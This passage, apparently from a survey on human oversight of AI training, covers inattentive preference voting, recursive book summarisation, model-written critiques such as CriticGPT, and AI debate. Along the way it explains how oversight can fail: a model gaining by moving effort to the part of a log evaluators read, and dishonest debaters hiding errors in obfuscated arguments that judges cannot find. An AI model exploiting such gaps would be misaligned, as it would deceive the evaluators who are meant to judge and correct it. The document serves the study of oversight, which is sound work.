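In the example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. They add up to 2 rather than zero, so no set of scores can produce these votes. Xing proves that some set of scores fits the votes exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero.

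A set of votes can pass the test and still give the wrong ranking. If the multiplier is the same for every pair, all real differences shrink or grow in proportion and the loops add up to zero, which is harmless. But the loops still add up to zero if every evaluator also likes length to the same degree, because each answer then gets extra points for its length. The scores fit perfectly, but they combine quality and length, which cannot be separated using the votes alone.

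### Why more votes don't settle it

Suppose 60% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, so that the log-odds are about 0.4. At least three accounts would explain this:

| Account | Default | Multiplier | Real difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is slightly better, and people notice | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A is much better, but most people miss it | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| A is worse, but people like its length | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |

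A million votes would measure the 0.4 very precisely but wouldn't help determine which of the three rows is correct. Xing shows that, in general, any proposed qualities and multipliers can fit the observed votes if the defaults are chosen to match. A larger reward model doesn't help, because it learns from the same votes.

A developer who adds an assumption, for instance that defaults depend only on length, could estimate the effect of length and subtract it. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so subtracting the whole effect would also remove that real advantage.

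Even without defaults, low attention makes votes much less informative. Suppose the developer knows the multiplier and only wants to find out which of two answers is better, given that the real difference is either δ or −δ. To keep the chance of error at or below α, any method needs at least this many votes:

$$n \ge \frac{2(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta\delta \tanh(\beta\delta/2)}$$

For a difference of 1 and an error of at most 5%, the lower bound is 4 votes at a multiplier of 1 and 325 at a multiplier of 0.1. A simple majority vote would need 11 votes in the first case and about 1,080 in the second. When the multiplier is small, the number of votes grows with the inverse of its square, so a tenth of the attention requires roughly a hundred times as many votes, and no number of votes is enough when the multiplier is zero.

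Developers choosing pairs for further labelling have reason to pick those where they expect a nearly even split, because under the Bradley–Terry model a vote on such a pair gives the most information about the difference between the two answers. But if the split is even because nobody notices the difference, extra votes give almost no information about it.

### When evaluators either attend or guess

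Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simpler model of careless annotation. For each pair, an annotator either attends or flips a coin. If they attend with probability a, and a share p of attentive people prefer answer A, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{2} + a\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 60% of votes are attentive (a) and 90% of those go to A (p), A gets 74% of all votes. An even split is also ambiguous here, since it occurs either when attentive votes are evenly divided (p is 50%) or when no votes are attentive (a is zero). The main difference from Xing's model is that inattentive annotators guess at random here, whereas in Xing's model a default pulls all their votes in the same direction.

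The two models also disagree about serious faults. In the database log example, making the fault ten times as serious barely changed the vote, because most of the random readers never saw a warning. In Xing's formula, a multiplier of about 0.135 gives the clean log its 63% of the vote when the fault is the original one, but over 99% when it is the more serious one. To match the actual result for the more serious fault, the multiplier would have to fall to about 0.014.

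The attend-or-guess model describes unread text better, but a multiplier seems more suitable when evidence builds up gradually, as when an argument looks weaker the longer someone thinks about it.

Random guessing can also make votes fail the cycle test, even if every pair gets the same attention. Suppose three answers have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and evaluators attend half the time and guess otherwise. Attentive evaluators would prefer the better answer 88% of the time in each adjacent pair and 98% of the time in the remaining pair. Guessing lowers these shares to 69% and 74%. The log-odds are then 0.80 for each adjacent pair and 1.05 for the remaining pair, so the sum around the loop is about 0.55 instead of zero. The ranking is still correct, so a failed test doesn't by itself mean the wrong answer came first.

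### Cycles in the Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. A cycle here might compare model A with B, B with C and C with A. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a remainder that runs around loops. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, weighted by the number of votes. Some remainder is inevitable with a limited number of votes, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The remainder averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in only about 0.8% of them. The actual votes are therefore unlikely to have come from any single set of scores.

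However, the result depends somewhat on how ties are handled. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level. Counting ties may dilute a real pattern, but leaving them out may discard many of the votes in which people missed a difference.

The finding is consistent with unequal attention but doesn't establish it, because inattention is only one possible cause. The data pool many voters and many kinds of prompt, and pooling alone can create cycles. If one group of voters mostly asks for code and another for poems, each group's votes could fit a single ranking perfectly even if the combined votes don't. A steady share of random votes could also create cycles, as the previous example showed. Xing acknowledges the pooling problem and notes that the site chose which pairs to show.

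The effect is also small. The same calculation gives a cyclic share of about 31% in the example with answers A, B and C, so the Arena votes come much closer to fitting a single ranking. This doesn't rule out a large default. If all voters liked long answers equally, models that write long answers would rank too high, and the cycle test would not detect it.

### What response times can add

If a developer can't distinguish between the explanations using votes alone, they need another measurement. The time a person takes to vote is an obvious candidate because a website can easily record it.

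Xing tested the idea on an older dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the real difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

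Still, 0.035 bits is low. The difference had four possible sizes, including zero, and identifying one of four equally likely sizes takes 2 bits. A developer would have to average many response times to learn much about one pair.

Some people also noticed the same differences much better than others. When Xing fitted a curve to each person's choices, the steepest slope was six times the shallowest. This slope is the multiplier in the formula for votes, although here it also reflects eyesight and effort. If different people judge different pairs of answers, the multiplier could therefore vary from pair to pair.

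Comparing chatbot answers is very different from comparing bars. Both bars were fully visible, and a small difference between them was hard to see only because it was small. The experiment didn't include a large difference that someone could miss completely, like a false claim in the last paragraph of an answer. A person who missed that claim might hesitate as long as they would over two equally good answers, or might quickly pick the longer one. Response time probably reflects the difference people perceive, so it may not show that they missed a larger one.

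A study of text by de Langis and colleagues found some sign of the expected pattern. Annotators who disagreed had read somewhat more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who checked emissions figures took 55 seconds on average whether they were right or wrong.

Chang and colleagues trained a model on mouse movements and eye positions to predict which answer a person would choose. It was right 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the test pairs to help pick the 50 most useful features. In a study by He and colleagues, however, behavioral data made predictions worse. Language models were given examples of an annotator's past choices and asked to predict new ones. Adding the raw log of clicks and mouse movements reduced accuracy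 from 48.9% to 45.7% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% for helpfulness. The researchers suggest that summaries, such as the total time spent on each reply, might work better. Chang and colleagues' features were largely of that kind.

Accuracy rose more, to 50.5% and 53.7%, when He and colleagues asked annotators to explain their choices. But recording an explanation took about five times as long as making the judgment.

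To correct for inattention, a developer needs to know how a person would have voted after reading both answers in full. All of these models predict only how the person will vote, so the developer would have to collect some votes cast after full readings for comparison.

### Monitoring and paying annotators

A developer can also try to get people to pay more attention. The usual way to monitor annotators is to compare their work with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. They propose judging annotators by how consistent each person's own answers are, since someone who answers at random will contradict themselves more often than someone who pays attention.

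They then ask how to base pay on this monitoring, comparing a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, the company would do best if it could observe quality directly, and both schemes approach that ideal as the company checks more of each annotator's work. The shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n with steadily rising pay, where n is the number of checked samples, and more slowly with the threshold bonus, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Doubling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall by half with steadily rising pay and by about a third with the bonus.

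A company can only reward what it measures, though. Checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves can expose guessing, but someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Someone who always stops reading at the same point will also look reliable. The incentive may also be too weak to matter. Beck and colleagues offered workers a bonus for accuracy and found no meaningful effect.

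### Fewer votes with more care

Instead of paying for more votes, a developer can spend the same money on slower ones. In 2024, Mallen and Belrose studied how to balance the quantity and quality of labels. Under a rough rule from Xing's analysis, a careful vote that takes ten times as long as a quick one is worth the extra time if it raises the multiplier by a factor of more than the square root of ten, or about 3.2. None of these studies measured how the multiplier changes with the time spent on each vote, so a developer would have to measure that for their own task.

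Liu, Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that more careful labels produce better reward models. They had the same annotators check three comparable sets of preference pairs under different conditions and trained a reward model on each. The reward model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on the kind of task and what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they followed a strict protocol that also let them use search engines and other AI models.

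The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators checked them, so the first gain may be noise, though the last almost certainly isn't. Besides taking more care, the annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, which gave them information that wasn't in the answers. The improvement therefore came from addressing missing information and lack of expertise as well as inattention.

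In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a small reward model to outperform the best earlier open model. But AI systems had supplied many of the labels in both sets, so this isn't a direct comparison between hurried and careful people.

### When quick comparisons beat slow scoring

*JudgmentBench* complicates the case for slower judgments. Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief. The researchers had prompted a model to write excellent, good and intermediate work. Each lawyer compared outputs in pairs for some tasks and, for others, scored each output with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each that legal experts had written for that task.

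Comparisons were both faster and better at recovering the intended order. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and preferred the higher-level output 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores took 4.73 minutes each and put the higher-level output ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. (Lawyers saw each output in two different comparisons, so 1.92 minutes understates how long they had to get to know it.)

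When the lawyers judged faster, they were also answering a different question, so these results don't show that less time leads to better judgments. A rubric directs attention to fixed criteria, and on about three quarters of them, outputs from different levels received the same score. Much of the extra time therefore went to criteria on which the outputs didn't differ. Slower comparisons might have done better than either method, but the study didn't require any group to make them.

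The lawyers may also have decided quickly because they were influenced by length. Higher-level outputs tended to be longer, and a lawyer can see which of two documents is longer without reading them. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues had the lower-quality outputs rewritten to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. Assuming that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the preference for the better output beyond the 50% expected by chance.

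By the same arithmetic, the better output would lose slightly more often than it won when it was shorter. If the 66% applied to all the comparisons, quality apart from length would account for only about 6 of the 17 percentage points by which the lawyers beat chance. Comparisons would then score about 56%, hardly better than rubrics, although length may have raised the rubric scores too.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole effect as a bias, since a good legal analysis may need to be long to cover exceptions and details. The rewriting may also have added useful material to the weaker outputs. Still, reversing the lengths helped separate the effect of length from that of quality. More votes on the original pairs could not have done this, because the better answers were also the longer ones. A developer could run a similar check on a sample of everyday preference data by changing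 the length or format of one answer, keeping its content as close to the original as possible, and collecting new votes.

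## Long summaries: dividing the reading and adding written critiques

An evaluator can read two summaries of a novel in a couple of minutes, but can't tell which is better without knowing the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced this problem at OpenAI when they trained a model to summarise whole books, as described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. Collecting tens of thousands of judgments that way would have been far too expensive.

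### One small step at a time

Wu and colleagues divided the task. A program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where it can. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, the model summarises that, and the process repeats until one summary covers the whole book. At each step the model also receives summaries of what came before, to give it context.

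People supervised single steps. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared the model's own summaries of the same text, and Wu and colleagues used their choices for RLHF in the usual way. Labelers were told to judge a summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so someone judging the summary of the whole book checked it against a few shorter summaries without reading the book.

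For a book of 120,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words, the steps look roughly like this:

| What the summary covers | Number of summaries | Source text for one judgment, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One passage | 200 | 600 tokens |
| Ten passages | 20 | 1,280 tokens |
| Up to eight groups of ten | 3 | 1,536 tokens |
| The whole book | 1 | 1,152 tokens |

Judging the final summary takes less than 1% as much reading as the book itself. But someone who judged all 224 summaries would read up to 151,000 tokens, a quarter more than the book contains. Dividing the book saves time because evaluators judge only a sample of the steps and rely on the model to do the others equally well. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons of single steps, people could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

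Even a very lopsided sample could work. One version of the model trained only on the opening of each book, which was the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them. That is about 6% of the book in the table, but this version did about as well as those trained on steps from the whole book. Reading only the top of the database log worked much worse, because the agent could gain by moving its effort to the part the evaluators read. With the books, each step earned its own reward, and summarising passage 150 is much like summarising passage 3, so the model probably had little to gain by neglecting the later passages.

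### Ratings from people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues tested whether good steps produce a good summary. They had two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Each labeler wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and the other labeler's from 1 to 7.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Labelers complained that the model's summaries read like lists of events, confused the characters and often missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out the fact that he was president.

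A model's summary of *In an Instant* shows why only someone who had read the novel could judge the summary's accuracy. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors, including her friend Mo. In the summary, Mo dies and Finn doesn't appear. People who had read the book gave the summary an average of 1.5 for accuracy. Someone who had only the summary might have wondered why Mo turns up later at a wedding, but couldn't have known that the girl who died was Finn.

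Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than any of the single steps, because errors accumulate from one level of summary to the next. In the book above, a fact has to pass through four summaries to reach the top. If each summary preserves it 90% of the time, which is the rate an evaluator checking single steps would see, the fact reaches the top intact only about 66% of the time.

More training on the upper steps should in principle have helped, but it didn't, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this. One possibility they suggest is that labelers agreed less with one another when working from less coherent summaries, so errors in the lower-level summaries also made judgments at the upper steps less reliable.

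### What no single passage shows

Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, the model summarised it as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A labeler who saw only the same passage could easily have approved the summary.

This labeler has read every word on the screen and makes the mistake because information is missing, not for lack of time or attention. The people who watched the robotic hand through one camera had the same problem. Dividing the task replaces effective partial observability with ordinary partial observability. The observation function now depends on the program that cuts up the book. One advantage is that the developer knows exactly what each evaluator saw.

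Some information doesn't survive any way of cutting up the book. Wu and colleagues mention clues in a mystery that only matter once the ending is known, and small signs of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary although together they are a main theme of the book. A small test of theirs suggests how much depends on knowing in advance what will matter. They took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked how many they could answer from the final summary. They could answer 10 correctly from ordinary summaries, and 29 when the model had received the question at every step. (Some of the questions seem to have belonged to the wrong book, so neither figure could have come close to 100.)

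In reply to these objections, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn which parts of a task to separate instead of relying on fixed cuts. Evaluators could also use the lower summaries as a guide to the book, opening the original text whenever something looked odd. Wu and colleagues found this second approach appealing, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, and using it would have made the labelers' task harder. Models can now take in a whole novel without dividing it, but evaluators still need the division because they can't spend 12 hours on each judgment.

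They also point out that dividing the reading lets an evaluator check a claim in the final summary by tracing it through the lower-level summaries to the passage it came from. For the book above, that means reading at most about 4,600 tokens, or less than 4% of the text. This works well for false claims, such as Mo's death, but not for omissions, because a missing fact gives the evaluator nothing to trace.

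### Critiques that tell an evaluator where to look

Another approach keeps the task whole and gives the evaluator a list of possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using shorter texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Each summary covered one topic from the text, and labelers had to report as many faults in it as they could. Half of the labelers worked alone. The others saw eight critiques written by a model, such as "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game", and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

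Labelers with critiques reported about 50% more faults. Unaided labelers found something wrong with 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average, while aided labelers found something wrong with 78% and rated them 4.9. Most of the additional faults were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the help cost no extra time:

| Critiques shown | Average time per summary | Faults reported per summary |
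| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.27 minutes | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.82 minutes | 1.06 |
| 8 | 6.26 minutes | 1.31 |

Labelers who saw critiques could have listed more complaints because they agreed with whatever the model suggested. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Unaided labelers found that flaw 27% of the time and aided ones 45%. The writers of these summaries also judged every other complaint. They considered 73% of the unaided labelers' complaints valid and 71% of the aided labelers', so labelers were not adopting the critiques blindly. But because aided labelers made more complaints overall, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

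RLHF usually needs a choice between two outputs, so better fault-finding doesn't automatically produce better training data. Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on that task, measuring accuracy against the combined verdict of five people. Critiques written by people made a single labeler's choices significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model sped up the comparisons, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

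### No time limit, and most planted flaws missed

Casper and colleagues cite this study for their claim that people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The closest figure in the study is that unaided labelers found 27% of the planted flaws and missed the other 73%. But people wrote the summaries with planted flaws to mislead, so the figure doesn't show how often readers miss serious errors in a model's ordinary summaries.

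Even so, it seems to count against the idea that the evaluators' problem is a lack of time. Casper and colleagues list it under difficult tasks, where people judge badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. But Saunders and colleagues say their task "isn't actually a hard task for human labelers".

The labelers also didn't use unlimited time. Their instructions were to read only as much of the text as they needed. At 250 words a minute, texts of this length take 6 to 12 minutes to read, and the average labeler in the table finished both reading and writing in a little over 6. If the texts in that earlier version were about as long, many labelers can't have read to the end. They stopped because they thought they had done enough, not because of a time limit.

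The critiques are further evidence that understanding wasn't the main obstacle. They contained only information already in the text and the summary, yet the share of planted flaws that labelers found rose by 18 percentage points. In those cases, people could recognise the flaw once something drew their attention to it, much as all the radiologists could see the gorilla afterwards. Labelers with critiques still missed 55% of the flaws. Some of those flaws may have been too hard for them to understand, or the model may never have mentioned them.

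Evaluators can run out of time, but they can also stop before using all of it. A developer who gives them an hour instead of ten minutes may gain little unless the evaluators also have a reason to keep reading or some idea of where to look.

### Faults that a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic can only direct attention to a fault it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model both to write critiques and to score how likely a summary was to contain any flaw. They compared these abilities by using each to choose the better of two summaries. In one version, the summary scored as less likely to contain a flaw won. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the critiques were, and the summary with the less serious critique won.

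The score selected better summaries than the critiques did, and larger models didn't narrow the gap. This suggests that the model could often detect a poor summary without being able to describe its flaws. But the score may partly reflect other cues, such as the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often had flaws. The score also did better in a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better in addition and in questions about short texts, perhaps because a validity check gave them an advantage.

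A bad score is much less useful than a critique to an evaluator in a hurry. The score gives them a reason to distrust a summary, but they still have to read the text to find out why. Pointing them to the relevant text saves time. When Saunders and colleagues had the model add quotations to its critiques to show where each fault lay, labelers finished almost a minute sooner, though they found no more faults. Highlighting the longest string of words that the critique shared with the text saved nearly as much time.

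### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested critiques of code that ChatGPT wrote for its users. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that quoted parts of a program and commented on what was wrong with each.

Training a critic on human ratings raises the original problem again, since the person rating a critique may not be able to verify an obscure complaint or notice what the critique left out. To address this, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into working answers and write down what they had done. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug. They also tried each bug on an existing critic and were supposed to keep only bugs it missed at least once in three attempts. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse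 in automated tests.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on other inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced itself and a rater had already reported. The natural bugs are more realistic but easier, because one person had already found each of them. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for natural bugs and more than 80% for inserted ones. The results for people alone, the critic alone and the two together were broadly as follows:

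| Reviewer | Real problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Most of the programs were short, so the contractors had plenty of time to read everything, but they still caught fewer bugs than a model. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: contractors working alone made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, and some of the bugs were very hard. The first reason again seems to have more to do with effort than with time or knowledge, although people may also make few comments because they can't see anything else wrong.

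CriticGPT also found faults in work that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which were unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of the time they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated flawless answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, since the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. Some reviewers may also have deferred to it, as radiologists sometimes do with their software.

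McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted judgments. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that it might not, because a critic could replace the scattered mistakes of many people with one consistent bias that a model could learn to exploit during training.

### What false alarms cost

A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs, and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could control this balance when the critic was already trained. For each program they generated 28 critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

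$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of places in the code that it comments on, and λ sets how much each additional comment counts. A higher λ selects longer critiques, which cover more real problems and contain more false ones. A contractor working with CriticGPT did better than any setting of λ, inventing less than a critic that covered as many problems. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each.

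For an evaluator with little time, the balance matters a great deal. Take the log of 1,000 lines with three warnings again, and suppose that the evaluator has ten minutes and reads ten lines a minute. Now a critic marks suspicious lines. It always marks the three warnings, but the evaluator needs a minute to check each mark and picks marks at random:

| Lines marked | False alarms | Chance of finding at least one warning |
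| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 100% |
| 20 | 17 | 89% |
| 60 | 57 | 43% |
| 100 | 97 | 27% |

With 100 marks, the critic catches every warning, but the evaluator is no better off than without it, because checking its false alarms uses all the attention it was supposed to save. Listing the most likely faults first would help, and Saunders and colleagues sorted their critiques this way.

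False alarms take time to check, and they can also lead evaluators to the wrong judgment. An evaluator who has dismissed thirty in a row may dismiss the next one even if it is real, just as radiologists seem to demand stronger evidence when cancers are rare. An evaluator who dismisses too few will reject good work because of a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT still invented many bugs, and that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Their contractors had 50 minutes for a short program, which was enough time to check every comment. The same critic might be much less useful to someone with ten minutes and a long log.

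### Does the person still add anything?

In an earlier study that McAleese and colleagues cite, people working with a model answered exam and reading questions more accurately than either did alone. But in their own 2024 study, contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments and less often added their own, and their joint critiques covered no more problems than CriticGPT's did alone.

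This contribution will probably shrink further as critics improve. Suppose a critic finds 80% of faults, and the person reviewing its comments wrongly deletes 10% of the correct ones. That loses 8 faults in every 100, so the person has to find 8 of the 20 that the critic missed to break even. If the critic finds 95% and the person still deletes 10% of the correct comments, the pair loses 9.5 faults and can gain at most the 5 that the critic missed, so it will find fewer faults than the critic alone. The person can still help by removing false alarms.

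Models have improved greatly since CriticGPT, so its results can't show which side of that line a current critic is on. More recent evidence comes from the radiologists, though their software marked images and didn't write critiques. Of the cancers that the software missed, readers in the 2026 study by Taib and colleagues found far fewer when they used it than when they read without it. The software alone would have found none of these cancers, so readers using it did better than the software alone but worse than they did unaided. A trial that compared assisted readers only with the software would have made this look like a success.

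The cancers in that study were informative because the software had missed them. Developers can test a critic the same way, since CriticGPT's contractors already planted bugs that an existing critic tended to miss. Evaluators would review such outputs with and without the critic's comments, in the same amount of time. They would also review ordinary outputs, to show how many of the critic's false alarms they remove.

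## Debate before a judge who reads only a few passages

When a critic invents faults, the evaluator has to check each complaint against the record. Debate hands part of that checking to a second model. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements for and against the answers. A human judge decides which model gave more true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself. After training, users would get the model's answer without a debate.

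The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, the best way to win is to be right, and training should push both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment, since whether it holds may depend on the kind of question and the kind of judge.

### One line of a thousand

In the earlier example of the database agent's 1,000-line log, one model, the defender, says that the transfer went well. The other, the challenger, has read the whole log and replies that line 412 records a value too long for its column. The defender calls this a routine message. The challenger then quotes line 415, where the stored address breaks off in the middle of a street name. The judge can decide after reading these two lines. An evaluator who read 100 lines at random would have missed every warning 73% of the time.

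The challenger doesn't need to mention the other two warnings, because one decisive fault is enough. But it must commit to the fault it picks. In Irving and colleagues' example of a proof thousands of pages long, the challenger must name the first mistake. If the defender shows that this step is sound, the challenger can't move on to another one.

Sometimes no single line shows that a claim is false. Suppose each line of a 1,000-line log gives the number of records copied at that point, and the defender says they add up to 250,000 when the true total is 249,400. Irving and colleagues describe a way to settle such disputes, with a count of prime numbers as their example. The defender must give separate totals for the first 500 lines and the last 500. If these add up to 250,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the challenger says which. The defender splits that half again, and after at most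 ten splits the two models disagree about a single line, which the judge reads. A log of a million lines would take 20 splits, and the judge would still read only one line.

Debate saves the judge so much reading because the judge relies on the challenger to read everything and object to whatever is false. If the challenger misses an error, the judge won't learn of it. The passages the judge sees must also be genuine, so the models need a way to quote the record without being able to alter the quotes.

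### Six pixels out of 784

Irving and colleagues tried a very simple version with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw a whole 784-pixel image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six.

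| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debated pixels, liar names a digit in advance | Debated pixels, liar names no digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two in the main version of the debate. The comparison is still fair because the liar could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits for each image, so the honest debater had to be able to beat all nine.

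The judge saw less than 1% of the image in every case, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of pixels. This suggests that when an evaluator can read only a little of the evidence, it matters a great deal who selects it. But the judge was a program that couldn't see the rest of the image and never got tired or bored. The debaters also played almost perfectly, because they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could test them on the judge.

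Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only lit pixels. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, a debater would want to show the dark gap where an 8 has a stroke. Omissions were hard to check in Wu and colleagues' book summaries for a similar reason.

### What the complexity argument assumes

Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a lot from debate. Computer scientists call a method efficient if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An efficient judge working alone can solve the class of problems called P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can settle problems in NP, such as large sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find.

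A second model that replies to the first extends the range further. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with the first model after hearing its statement x and the reply y about question q. The first model wins under perfect play if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

that is, if it can make some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one of them. An amateur can't tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score after two champions have played to the end.

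The result requires perfect play, which may take unlimited computing power, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve anything like it.

The judge in this theorem also has time to read every word of the question, including any record that comes with it, because the judge is allowed polynomial time. The theorem is about reasoning that is too long for the judge to follow. For records that are too long to read, Irving and colleagues use a separate rule that lets the debaters reveal small parts of them, as in the MNIST experiment.

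*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects to the focus on computation, arguing that an AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned. With the log, the debaters' main advantage is indeed knowing what line 412 contains, and they can share this by quoting the line. Something a model had learned from millions of examples would be much harder to quote.

### A flaw that neither side can find

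In the log, an honest challenger can always point to the fault. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that honest debaters often could not do this when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and the honest opponent would know the conclusion was false but be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

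Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick a number X and make two claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could identify a false claim for any X would be able to factor the number.

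Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To make one, the debater picks a claim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After the debater does this many times, the argument probably includes several false claims, all of which sound like something an honest debater would say. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who rejected all such arguments would reject many good ones.

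If nobody knows where the error is, the judge can only check steps at random. A judge who checks 100 steps of a 1,000-step argument with one error will find it 10% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power narrows the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers.

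*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a later design in which both debaters work in polynomial time and the judge does even less work. An honest debater can win without unlimited computing power, as long as it can work through a complete argument in steps a person could check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often can't do this. An expert may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90% sure of an answer and still be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could follow.

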